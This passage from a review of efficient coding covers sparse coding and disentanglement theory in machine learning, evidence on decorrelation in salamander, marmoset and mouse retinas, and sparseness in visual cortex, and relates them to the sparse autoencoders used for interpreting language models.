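In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, reached a similar result by penalizing activity directly. They treated each small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of learned patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that change from patch to patch. Training minimizes

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

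The left-hand term is the squared error over all the pixels, and the right-hand term penalizes activity, with σ as a fixed scale. Three choices of the cost function S, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), gave much the same results.

The algorithm's inner loop keeps the patterns fixed and finds the best weights for one patch. Each weight grows the more its pattern matches the patch and falls the more overlapping patterns already account for the same pixels, while the activity penalty pulls it towards zero. The outer loop then changes each pattern slightly, in proportion to its weight, to reduce the remaining error. The algorithm also rescales each pattern to keep the variance of every weight the same. Otherwise, tiny weights and huge patterns could make the activity penalty arbitrarily small.

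The SAEs that researchers now apply to language models minimize almost the same quantity as Olshausen and Field's method. The main difference is that an SAE computes its entries in a single pass through an encoder, while their inner loop solves a small optimization problem for every image patch.

They first tested the algorithm on artificial images made from known sparse ingredients, some of them overlapping, and it recovered the ingredients. They then trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs taken in the American northwest, using about 400,000 presentations. Nearly all the patterns became short, oriented edges or bars at particular places and scales. The match with simple cells was good but not exact. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared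 with about 1.5. The kurtosis of the weights rose from 7 to 20 during training. Even random patterns gave 7, because the inner loop makes the weights somewhat sparse for any set of patterns, so a sparse code does not by itself show that the patterns are the right ones.

Olshausen and Field also whitened the photographs before training, which roughly decorrelated the pixels, but the edge patterns appeared only when they added a penalty on activity. PCA on similar photographs gave patterns that spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority of them resembled no known cells in the cortex. PCA also gives patterns that look identical for random noise with the same amplitudes at each spatial frequency, because pairwise correlations don't distinguish photographs from such noise.

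In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) generated new images whose statistics matched those of a picture of squiggly lines. When they matched the joint statistics of every pair of pixels within an 8-pixel radius, no lines appeared. Matching the statistics of nine-pixel blocks reproduced short stretches of line. A line involves at least three points at once, so a method that uses only pairwise statistics cannot find it.

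Word representations offer a rough test of whether the choice of axes affects how well people can interpret them. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, review a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues that compared singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, with a sparse, non-negative code. The two predicted people's behaviour and fMRI recordings about equally well. On a test of whether people could make sense of individual dimensions, precision was 46% for singular value decomposition and 92% for the sparse code. Since the sparse code was also non-negative, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from sparsity.

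### Independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear

ICA and sparse coding both assume that the data are a linear mixture, but photographs generally are not. For example, no fixed set of weights turns a ball's position into pixel values. Researchers who wanted one unit for position and another for colour, a goal they call disentanglement, hoped that training a nonlinear network to produce independent outputs would be enough.

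In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that statistical independence alone is not enough to make units meaningful. Suppose z is a vector of two or more independent latent variables, the hidden quantities assumed to have generated the data. There are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

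Such a function is easy to build for two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. It stretches each variable separately until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and squeezes each result back to an even spread between 0 and 1. The rotation leaves the Gaussian pair independent, so the final pair is independent too. But changing only the first original variable can change both new ones: (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, while (0.9, 0.5) moves to about (0.82, 0.82). Linear ICA can handle the original variables because an even spread over a square is not symmetric under rotation. The nonlinear stretching makes the distribution Gaussian, which introduces that symmetry, so independence alone no longer identifies the original variables.

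Suppose position and colour vary independently and a process g turns them into pictures. Another process, which undoes the scrambling f and then applies g, would produce the same pictures equally often from the scrambled variables. A representation with one unit for each original variable mixes the scrambled ones, and nothing in the pictures shows which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that unlimited data would not help.

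The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent, that the learner sees only the data, and that the process generating the data could be anything. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold without independence, but the theorem does not apply if either of the other two assumptions fails. Labels, or the order of frames in a video, give the learner information beyond the individual images. Real processes also have structure, which a learner with a suitable built-in preference, such as for linear mixing, might exploit.

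To see whether existing methods had such preferences, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of simple images. These networks compress each image into a short list of slightly noisy numbers and rebuild the image from the list. The six methods they compared all add a pressure meant to encourage each entry in the list to track one factor. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in how well entries tracked single factors. Method and strength of the pressure together accounted for 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point.

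Stronger pressure also made the noisy lists less correlated, but it generally made the noise-free lists, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated. One method directly penalized correlations in the noise-free lists and kept them low, but it did not separate the factors consistently better than the other methods. The theorem would lead one to expect this result, though the networks were small, the images were toy-like, and nobody asked people to interpret the units.

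### Penalizing more than pairwise correlation

Pairwise correlations can be almost zero while one unit is entirely redundant. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, give the example of a unit that is the scaled sum of many independent ones. With 100 of them, the sum has a correlation of only 0.1 with each, yet the 100 together determine it exactly.

They therefore replaced the pairwise penalty in Barlow Twins with a second network, the predictor, which takes a random half of a representation's entries and predicts the rest. The main network learns to make those predictions fail. In one version the predictor was a linear regression, solved exactly at each step. In others it was a small network with one or three layers, trained alongside the main one. The table gives the percentage of images that a simple classifier labelled correctly from the resulting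 representations, on three standard image collections.

| Redundancy penalty | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.7 | 34.1 | 50.8 |
| Pairwise correlations (Barlow Twins) | 92.2 | 70.9 | 80.3 |
| Linear predictor, solved exactly | 92.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| One-layer trained predictor | 90.4 | 67.7 | 76.2 |
| Three-layer trained predictor | 86.7 | 47.7 | 64.3 |

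Penalizing redundancy worked far better than not penalizing it. Without a penalty, a network can satisfy the rest of the loss even if every unit carries the same signal. Penalizing redundancy beyond pairs of units brought no clear gain, and the nonlinear predictor did much worse. Zollikofer and colleagues conclude there is no evidence that removing more complex redundancy helps.

The failure of the three-layer version is hard to interpret because the main network also removed less redundancy when the predictors had two or more layers, so training may have gone badly. The one-layer version is more informative because it left the least redundancy by every measure on CIFAR-10 and still scored below the exact linear version. All these scores measure usefulness for classification, so they don't show whether any units became easier to read. Even perfect independence would not have guaranteed that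 they would, by Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

### What labels and an energy cost can add

The impossibility theorem does not cover learning from labels, which is how most classifiers are trained. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out what a network can recover when it has labels. In their model, n latent variables z generate an input through a reversible function, and a network with m units turns the input into activity h(z). The probability of each label depends on weighted sums of the latents, passed through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Let r be the number of independent weighted sums that affect the labels. If the labels depend on every latent separately, r equals n.

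With enough units, meaning m at least as large as r, the best possible network is linear in the latents, however nonlinear the route from latents to input:

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed matrix and ν(z) is activity that has no effect on the output. The proof is short. A network with enough units can match the true label probabilities exactly, so the best one must do so. For any two labels a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then agree too:

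(u_a − u_b) · h(z) = (w_a − w_b) · z

Here the u's are the network's readout weights, and the w's are the true weights on the latents. The right-hand side is linear in z, so the part of h(z) that affects the output must also be linear.

Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer. They added its activity for an image of an elephant to its activity for an image of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembled its activity for an image containing both. Adding the pixels of the two images did not produce a similar match.

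Linear recovery is a strong result, but the mixing matrix A can still be any matrix of the right rank. If the latents are uncorrelated and the network recovers all of them, whitening the layer would narrow A down to a rotation but would not determine which rotation.

With fewer than r units, even linear recovery generally fails. The network can no longer match all the probabilities, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best compromise is generally nonlinear. They tested this with r = 8 and between 2 and 10 units. A nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one with fewer than 8 units, and equally well with 8 or more.

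### One latent per unit

Zhou and Klindt need several more conditions to get from a mixture to one latent per unit. There must be exactly as many units as latents, the labels must depend on all the latents, and neither latents nor units may be negative. Within each class, the latents must be independent and exponentially distributed, with most values near zero. Finally, among all the networks that predict the labels perfectly and have the same total variance within classes, training must produce the one with the least energy (average squared activity).

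Penalizing energy alone could not make each unit copy a single latent, because rotating a code leaves its total squared activity unchanged. The penalty works here because neither the latents nor the units' activities can be negative. If two latents in a class both have mean 1 and variance 1, a unit that copies one of them has an average squared activity of 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. A unit that mixes the two equally, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average squared activity is 3. The unit that would complete the rotation, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, would have a lower mean but would sometimes be negative, which is not allowed. In general, every product of two latents in the same unit adds to the energy, and energy is lowest when no unit mixes latents.

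In simulations with five latent variables, Zhou and Klindt measured the average correlation between each variable and its best-matching unit. Training was slow, and without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 runs passed an average correlation of 0.90 within a million updates. All 10 did with enough weight decay.

The correlation was 0.99 before the assumptions were broken one at a time. Moderate dependence between latents, or a different but similar distribution, lowered it only a little. Flipping the latents' signs at random lowered it much more, to 0.77 when 10% of the signs were flipped and to 0.05 when half were. Allowing negative activity in the units lowered it only to 0.97, as long as weight decay stayed on.

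### Recovering latents from too few units

There may also be more latents than units. The linear result still applies if the labels depend on only r weighted sums of the latents and the network has at least r units. Sparsity can then make it possible to tell which latents are active, despite the smaller number of units. Suppose three latents share two units, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) could come from the first two latents at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone at strength 2. An observer who knows that only one latent is active at a time can rule out the first explanation.

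The general condition is that at most k latents are active at a time and no two different combinations of that size produce the same weighted sums. Zhou and Klindt prove that a network trained to its optimum preserves this property, so its activity determines every latent, even those without their own unit. They present this as an explanation of why SAEs work.

The theorem shows that the latents can be recovered if the directions are known, but an SAE must also learn the directions. In a simulation with 16 latents and 8 units, a sparse decoder given the directions recovered the latents almost perfectly. An ordinary linear decoder recovered about half of their variance. A method that learned the directions from the activity alone, as an SAE does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true latents when one was active at a time, and a noticeably lower correlation when two or three were.

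### How far real networks meet the conditions

Zhou and Klindt argue that if some units in real systems have recovered genuine latents, the units that are easiest to interpret should also have the closest counterparts in other systems. They scored interpretability automatically and found this pattern in all 12 ordered pairs of four vision networks, and more weakly in language models. They also compared two macaques' inferior temporal cortices, which are involved in recognizing objects. There, the correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The network results fit their theory, but interpretable units could also recur because the networks had similar architectures or training images.

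Real networks break several of the conditions. Training never reaches a perfect optimum on unlimited data. The step from latents to input is not reversible when, for example, one object in a photograph hides another. Nobody knows how many latents there are, so it would be a coincidence if a network had exactly as many units as latents, and under the superposition hypothesis, features far outnumber units. Activity in a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative. Real concepts are often correlated, even within a class. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is that a true set of sparse latents may not exist, and they suspect no data could settle the question.

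Brains come closer to meeting the conditions for meaningful units, because firing rates cannot be negative and spikes use energy. But the prefrontal neurons that Rigotti and colleagues recorded respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, so these two conditions are evidently not enough to make every neuron represent a single latent variable.

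## Whether the retina decorrelates natural scenes

Premise 1, that brains decorrelate or sparsify their input, is most plausible in the retina. Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals and pass them through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, point out that humans have about 100 photoreceptors for every fibre in the nerve. Barlow's later case against compression rested on the huge number of neurons in V1, so it is much weaker at this bottleneck.

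### The whitening filter

In *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, Atick and Redlich (1990) turned Barlow's original proposal into a calculation. Their theory is equivalent to his redundancy reduction when there is no noise, but with noise the two lead to very different codes.

Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, gives the derivation in terms of spatial frequency, f, which is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. Low frequencies carry the broad layout of a scene and high frequencies carry the fine detail. In natural images, power falls with frequency roughly as

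R(f) ∝ 1/f²

A filter that multiplies the amplitude at each frequency by K(f) produces an output with power K(f)²R(f). This power is the same at every frequency if

K(f) ∝ f

A flat spectrum means the outputs at different places are uncorrelated, so this filter whitens a whole image, just as we whitened two neighbouring cells in the earlier example.

Whitening works poorly at high frequencies, where it amplifies noise along with a weak image signal. Suppose, for illustration, that an image has power 100 at 1 cycle per degree and noise has power 1 at every frequency. At 10 cycles per degree, where the image's power has also fallen to 1, a whitening filter multiplies power by 100, raising both the image and the noise to 100. At 20 cycles per degree, the filtered noise would have four times the image's power. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, therefore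 proposed that the retina whitens its input only as far as the need to suppress noise allows. The gain of their filter rises with frequency, peaks, and then falls.

Expressed in retinal positions instead of frequencies, this filter has an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, like the receptive fields of many ganglion cells. Whitening alone doesn't determine that shape, because every rotation of a white code is also white. Atick obtained it by also assuming that all ganglion cells have the same receptive field at different positions, and that each receives input only from nearby photoreceptors.

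The theory also predicts that the best filter loses its surround as the light fades. Photons arrive at random, so the noise power is proportional to the light level, while the image power is proportional to the square of the light level. If the light becomes 100 times dimmer, the image power falls by a factor of 10,000 and the noise power by only 100. In the example above, the noise would then match the image at 1 cycle per degree instead of 10. The filter would have almost nothing left to whiten, so it would average the light over a patch. Measurements from cats and monkeys show a change of this kind.

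Atick compared the predicted filters with people's ability to see faint stripes at a range of light levels, and found reasonable agreement. He had to fix several constants, but none changed with the light level. He also multiplied measured filters by 1/f to see what they would do to a natural scene, and the result was flat at low frequencies. This is good evidence that the visual system as a whole is tuned to the statistics of scenes, but weaker evidence about the retina, because seeing stripes also involves the brain, and Atick didn't expect a close match with single ganglion cells.

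### Colour and the choice of axes

Atick's treatment of colour shows that decorrelation determines little about individual cells. Red-sensitive and green-sensitive photoreceptors respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals are correlated. Here too, whitening the signals does not determine the rotation, and Atick chose it by considering noise in the optic nerve.

In Atick's illustration for goldfish, the correlation between the red and green signals is 0.2. Relative to a single photoreceptor, their sum then has a variance proportional to 1.2 and their difference 0.8, so both are worth sending as they are. The result resembles the goldfish's "double-opponent" cells, which compare red with green at every point of their receptive fields. For primates he used a correlation of 0.85, which gives variances proportional to 1.85 and 0.15. A fibre carrying only the difference would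 transmit very little information relative to its noise. Atick therefore rotated the pair by about 45 degrees, so that both fibres had the same signal-to-noise ratio. Red light excites one of the resulting cells, mostly in the centre, and green light inhibits it, mostly in the surround, much like a common type of primate ganglion cell.

Both pairs of cells are decorrelated, but the goldfish pair is easier to label because one cell tracks brightness and the other tracks colour, while each primate cell mixes the two. On this account, the mixing protects the signal from noise but makes individual cells harder to interpret.

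### Thresholds do more than surrounds

In 2012, Xaq Pitkow and Markus Meister tested whether neighbouring ganglion cells fire independently, which none of the work above did. They projected a random flicker onto salamander retinas and recorded the ganglion cells' spikes. The flicker had the same long-range correlations as natural scenes, but no objects or edges. *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) later built on this experiment.

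The cells' responses were much less correlated than the flicker. For cells 300 micrometres apart, the retina removed 92% of the correlation that the receptive-field centres alone would have produced. Nonlinear responses accounted for about 60% of that reduction, the surround for about 25% and noise for about 15%, whereas the classical theory attributes all of it to the surround.

The main nonlinearity is a steep threshold. A ganglion cell stays silent for most inputs and fires a short burst when its input is unusually strong. Two cells with similar inputs reach their thresholds at slightly different moments, so their outputs are less correlated than their inputs. The effect is stronger between an ON cell, which responds to increases in light, and an OFF cell, which responds to decreases. Their inputs are negatively correlated, but their outputs are nearly uncorrelated because the two cells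 can't cross their thresholds at the same time and both are silent most of the time.

Firing this rarely was also efficient. Pitkow and Meister calculated that a cell averaging 1.1 spikes a second would carry the most information if it were silent 94.5% of the time and fired at 20 spikes a second the rest of the time. The median salamander cell carried 73% as much information as the best code with the same average firing rate. This supports the other half of premise 1, activation sparsity, at least for this stimulus.

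The same work shows that lower correlation does not always mean less redundancy. In a model of several neurons with strongly correlated inputs, raising the threshold made the outputs less correlated but more redundant. Noise also lowers correlations, but it does so by destroying information. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports correlations consistent with Pitkow and Meister's, but a correlation curve alone can't show that the code has become more efficient.

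Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried to find out where in the retina the threshold lies. They recorded 23 salamander ganglion cells during 40 minutes of flickering bars and fitted a two-stage model to each cell. In the first stage, several subunits each filter the image and apply their own threshold. In the second, the ganglion cell adds up the subunits' outputs and applies another threshold. The model was fitted without any data from bipolar cells, but the centres of its subunits matched the size of those measured in eight real bipolar cells. The subunits' thresholds averaged about three standard deviations above the mean input, a level that a Gaussian signal exceeds about one time in 1,000.

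Maheswaranathan and colleagues then fed the fitted model an artificial stimulus with natural correlations. Correlation was lowest just after the subunits' thresholds and rose slightly when the ganglion cells pooled the subunits' outputs. So most of the decorrelation seems to happen at the synapses between bipolar and ganglion cells, before the ganglion cell's own firing threshold. This is a prediction from a model fitted to uncorrelated flicker. They did not record the synapses' output during natural scenes.

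### Videos that move as the eye does

Eyes jump several times a second and drift slightly in between. Each jump changes the input to the whole retina at once. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, argue that earlier tests of decorrelation had left out these eye movements. They made videos by shifting photographs to match the recorded gaze of marmosets, a small species of monkey, viewing natural scenes. They then played the videos to pieces of retina from three marmosets while electrode arrays recorded the spikes of many ganglion cells at once.

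They focused on the four most numerous types of ganglion cell in the primate retina: ON and OFF parasol cells, which have larger receptive fields, and ON and OFF midget cells, which have smaller ones. For each pair of cells, they averaged each cell's responses over repeated showings of the same video, then compared the correlation between the two cells' averaged responses with the correlation between points in the video the same distance apart.

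| Marmoset cell type | Decorrelation between cells of this type | Do scenes with high local contrast raise the correlation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ON parasol | almost none | yes, the most |
| OFF parasol | partial | yes, less |
| ON midget | partial | yes, less |
| OFF midget | strong | no |

ON parasol cells were nearly as correlated as the video, whether they were close neighbours or further apart. Even neighbouring OFF midget cells often fired during different fixations (the periods between jumps). ON and OFF parasol cells were positively correlated with each other, although ON cells respond to light and OFF cells to dark.

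Karamanlis and colleagues also measured redundancy directly. If cells i and j carry I_i and I_j bits of information per second alone, and I_ij together, then their fractional redundancy is

C = (I_i + I_j − I_ij) / min(I_i, I_j)

For example, if each cell carries 10 bits a second and the pair carries 18, C is 0.2, because a fifth of what one cell carries is already available from the other. C is 0 if the cells carry independent information and 1 if one of them adds nothing. C could exceed 0.2 for parasol cells close together, especially ON cells. OFF midget pairs had much less redundancy and often none. When white noise, a random flicker without correlations, was shown to the same retinas, redundancy was low in all four cell types, so the redundancy depended on the structure of the natural videos.

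The results were similar in mice, for which the videos followed the horizontal gaze of freely moving animals. Of four related cell types, only sustained OFF alpha cells were strongly decorrelated. Some cells that respond to a particular direction of motion could be even more correlated than the video.

### Why noise does not explain the redundancy

Efficient coding allows some redundancy when signals are noisy, because a later stage can average two noisy copies of a signal to get a cleaner one. Karamanlis and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains the correlation between parasol cells. The videos were bright and high in contrast, and the cells' responses varied little from one showing to the next. ON parasol cells, the most correlated type, were also generally the most reliable, the opposite of what one would expect if correlation compensated for noise. In mice, too,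 the most correlated type was much more reliable than the least correlated one.

Cells can also share random fluctuations unrelated to the image, and in theory these noise correlations can help a population encode it. In these recordings they were small compared with the correlations caused by the video. Ding, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, found that noise correlations made it harder for a model of the salamander retina to distinguish similar images. The model did better when they shuffled its responses across repeated trials, which removed the shared noise but kept each cell's own.

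The noise explanation could still hold if parasol cells compensate for noise in midget cells. The whole population could then be efficient even though parasol cells look inefficient on their own. Karamanlis and colleagues think it is unclear whether the brain could combine the two cell types' signals this way, since the signals travel at different speeds and along separate pathways.

### How pooling makes cells fire together

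Their own explanation is that ganglion cells add up their inputs nonlinearly. Suppose an ON cell pools four subunits, and a pattern of fine stripes gives them inputs of +1, −1, +1 and −1 (again, invented numbers). If the cell simply added these, it would get 0 and not fire. If each subunit passes on only positive values, the total is 2 and the cell fires. If the stripes are shifted by one place for a neighbouring cell, its inputs are −1, +1, −1 and +1, and its total is also 2. An OFF cell reverses the signs and gets 2 as well. So when the eye lands on a textured part of a scene, all of these cells can fire together, wherever exactly the stripes fall. The surround doesn't cancel this effectively, perhaps because it is less sensitive than the centre to such fine patterns.

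To test the idea, Karamanlis and colleagues paired the 80 fixations in the marmoset video so that the two in each pair should have driven a linear receptive field about equally but differed in local contrast. The higher-contrast fixations contributed more to the correlation between ON parasol cells. Models with a single linear filter did not reproduce the differences between cell types.

They next modeled each cell with a grid of subunits, fitted the model to the cell's responses to flickering stripes, and picked out the fixations where its predictions differed most from a linear model's. These fixations accounted for most of the correlation between parasol cells and the positive correlation between ON and OFF parasol cells. Across the marmoset and mouse cell types, the more nonlinear types tended to decorrelate less, although with only eight types the trend was just statistically significant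 (p = 0.037).

This seems to contradict the salamander work, where nonlinearity caused most of the decorrelation. The most likely explanation is that the same threshold can increase or decrease correlations, depending on the input. Random flicker has no edges or patches of texture for neighbouring cells to detect together, so a threshold mainly reduces their shared signal. Natural scenes have both, and each eye movement brings them into many receptive fields at once. Differences between salamanders and monkeys may also contribute, since nobody has tested both stimuli on the same retinas to make this comparison.

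### Stronger surrounds that hardly whiten

*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) later tested the surround itself, using 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas that were shown both white noise and a natural movie with simulated eye movements. Efficient coding predicts a strong surround for the movie but none for white noise, which has no correlations to remove. It also predicts larger centres for the movie, because noise in the visual signal obscures the movie's fine detail more easily.

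For each cell, they fitted one model to the responses to white noise and another to the responses to the movie. Both models had a centre and a surround, followed by a nonlinearity. The surround was stronger for the movie in all four groups of cells: OFF midget, OFF parasol, ON parasol and a mixed group of large OFF cells. Centres grew only in the OFF midget cells. These changes were at least in the direction that the theory predicts.

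Vystrčilová and colleagues then passed the movie through the fitted filters and measured how much flatter its spectrum became. The filters had a negligible effect in three of the four groups. In ON parasol cells, the filters fitted to white noise flattened the spectrum by 3% and those fitted to the movie by 10%, measured at the frequency where the effect was greatest. (The paper's discussion gives 5% and 13%.) An artificial filter with a centre of the same size, designed to whiten the movie, flattened it by 88%. A surround can therefore become stronger under natural conditions and still whiten very little.

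These results are odd given the 2024 results. ON parasol cells have the only filters that whiten noticeably, yet their responses are the least decorrelated, while OFF midget cells have the most decorrelated responses despite filters that barely whiten. The difference between the two types must come largely from thresholds and pooling rather than the linear filter. The surround still matters, though. Karamanlis and colleagues found that models predicted too much correlation when their surrounds were estimated from white noise, and came much closer to the real values when the surrounds were estimated from flickering stripes.

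In their 2026 analysis, Vystrčilová and colleagues had no third stimulus for measuring the receptive fields after each condition, so some of the apparent change could reflect differences in how well each stimulus reveals a surround. They also stress that the retina might whiten by other means, including thresholds and small eye movements, and they don't reject efficient coding as a whole. The two marmoset studies share six authors, including Karamanlis, so neither independently confirms the other.

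### What survives of premise 1

The claim that the retina decorrelates natural scenes is too strong as a generalization. In both marmosets and mice, some types of ganglion cell do so under realistic conditions and others hardly do. The marmoset tissue in the 2024 study came from the periphery of the retina, and decorrelation might be more complete in the fovea, the small central area that provides the sharpest vision. But the exceptions are not a minor detail, since they include parasol cells, one of the most numerous types of ganglion cell in the primate retina.

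The evidence for activation sparsity in the retina is somewhat stronger than the evidence for decorrelation. Salamander retinal cells fire in brief bursts separated by long silences, and published recordings from macaques show a similar pattern. But the evidence that this pattern is close to the most efficient code comes from artificial flicker rather than natural scenes. The threshold that makes the cells fire sparsely also doesn't guarantee that they fire independently.

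The broader idea that the retina is adapted to natural scenes doesn't depend on decorrelation. In Ding and colleagues' model, the population distinguished natural changes to an image, especially local motion, better than random ones because its receptive fields changed with the scene. Price and Gavornik judge Barlow's hypothesis approximately correct for the retina, but they also report the common criticism that a frog needs to find flies more than it needs to compress everything it sees equally well.

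Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that correlations between cells could help the brain detect edges. A single parasol cell may fire because its patch of the scene became brighter or because an edge appeared there, and its firing rate alone doesn't show which. If a group of cells fires together, including both ON and OFF types, an edge is the more likely cause. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that the brain uses the correlations this way. If it does, an edge is easier to recognize from the correlation between cells than from any one cell, and a training term that pushed every such correlation towards zero would remove the signal that identifies it.

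## How far visual cortex decorrelates and sparsifies

The primary visual cortex, V1, has several hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerves have fibres, so it has little need to compress what the eyes send. It might still decorrelate or sparsify its input for other reasons. Fewer spikes use less energy, and Barlow argued late in his career that a sparse code makes it easier to learn how often things happen. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) disputes the idea that visual cortex is optimized for sparse activity, but describes it as one of the most established ideas in computational neuroscience.

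### Edge filters and larger images

The best-known evidence for sparse coding in V1 is that simple cells' receptive fields resemble the short, oriented edges that Olshausen and Field's algorithm learned when they penalized activity. Berkes and colleagues also cite some evidence from development. In work on kittens raised wearing goggles, sparse coding models predicted how the altered input would change the cells' receptive fields.

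Similar filters don't show that the cortex has a sparse code as its goal, because other goals also produce them. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) trained networks to remove random noise from small photographs, with no penalty on activity. Most units learned to stay off most of the time, since a silent unit passes on no noise, and many developed oriented edge or centre-surround filters. Sparsity and edge filters could both be by-products of coping with noise. The filters also explain only a small part of what real neurons do. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) fitted a linear filter to each neuron in recordings from mouse V1. On average, the filter predicted less than a quarter of the neuron's repeatable response to photographs.

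In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant (2000) recorded V1 neurons in awake macaques that either looked freely at natural scenes or saw images that simulated free viewing. Stimuli outside a neuron's receptive field can't make it fire on their own, but they can change its response to stimuli inside it. When the images also covered the region surrounding the receptive field, individual neurons became more selective, activity across the population became sparser, and the responses of pairs of neurons became much less correlated. The surround strengthened some responses and suppressed others.

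This is good evidence that context makes V1 activity sparser and less correlated than it would be if each neuron responded only to its own small patch of the image. It doesn't show whether V1 activity is as sparse as it could be. Any selective neuron is silent much of the time, whatever purpose its code serves, so a high sparseness score means little without a baseline.

### Sparseness with age and under anaesthesia

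Berkes and colleagues therefore looked at how sparseness changes. One of their measures was

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N)

where r stands for N firing rates. These can be the rates of N neurons at one moment, which gives population sparseness, or of one neuron at N moments, which gives lifetime sparseness. S is 0 if all the rates are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. With ten neurons, of which five fire equally and five are silent, it is about 0.56. As a further check, they calculated the share of neurons below a threshold at each moment, with the threshold set from the distribution of firing rates.

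A system that learns a sparse code should become sparser with experience. Berkes and colleagues trained a sparse coding model with 48 units, and all their measures of sparseness rose during training. They then analysed V1 recordings from 15 ferrets watching a film, at ages from about 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Sparseness fell with age on every measure, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. The neurons also became more dependent on one another.

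The other test by Berkes and colleagues used anaesthesia. Suppose that two units explain an input y as x₁ + 1.3x₂, and y is 2. The first unit could account for the input alone at a strength of 2, the second could at 1.54, or the two could share it in infinitely many ways. The units have to compete through connections with each other to settle on one of the sparse answers, in which only one unit is active. When Berkes and colleagues weakened these connections in the model, its activity became less sparse. The anaesthetic isoflurane seems to disrupt connections within the cortex more than it disrupts input from the eyes, so it should also make activity less sparse if the cortex works like the model. In three rats, activity instead became sparser as the anaesthesia deepened.

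The anaesthesia result comes from only 39 recorded units and depends on the assumption that isoflurane mainly disrupts the competition. The ferret result doesn't depend on that assumption, but each electrode picked up several neurons, which makes the absolute scores too low but shouldn't reverse a trend with age. A general rise in background firing would lower S, but it would also raise the threshold by the same amount, so it can't explain why the share of neurons below the threshold fell too.

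Both sets of findings could be right, because Vinje and Gallant compared smaller and larger images, while Berkes and colleagues compared ages and states of consciousness. Surrounding context could make V1's responses sparser even if V1 does not learn to maximize sparseness. Berkes and colleagues suggest that neurons become more dependent on one another because feedback from higher areas helps V1 interpret ambiguous parts of an image. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* reports that responses also become more redundant when monkeys learn a task.

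### Constant sparseness along the object-recognition pathway

Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, found that in macaques, V4, an intermediate area of the ventral stream, and the inferior temporal cortex, near its end, were equally sparse. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex were more selective about combinations of features, which on its own would tend to make them respond to fewer images, but they were also more tolerant of changes such as a shift in position.

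These can cancel out, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a neuron responds to a curve at one particular place, which occurs in 1 image in 10. A later neuron that also requires a corner nearby, equally common and independent of the curve, would respond to 1 image in 100. If it responds to the combination at any of ten places, that rises to roughly 1 in 10 again. The later neuron is then about as sparse as the first, even though it responds to a very different feature. That looks more like a fixed level of sparseness than one that increases at each stage.

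The limit on how much visual neurons fire doesn't seem especially tight. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. Complex cells in V1, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region, are active for a large share of natural images. Spike counts in both V1 and inferior temporal cortex are approximately exponential, which corresponds to S = 0.5. Without noise, an exponential distribution carries the most information for a given average firing rate, and it uses weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* reports sparser activity in mouse V1, but its main recordings came from anaesthetized animals.

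### The 1/n spectrum

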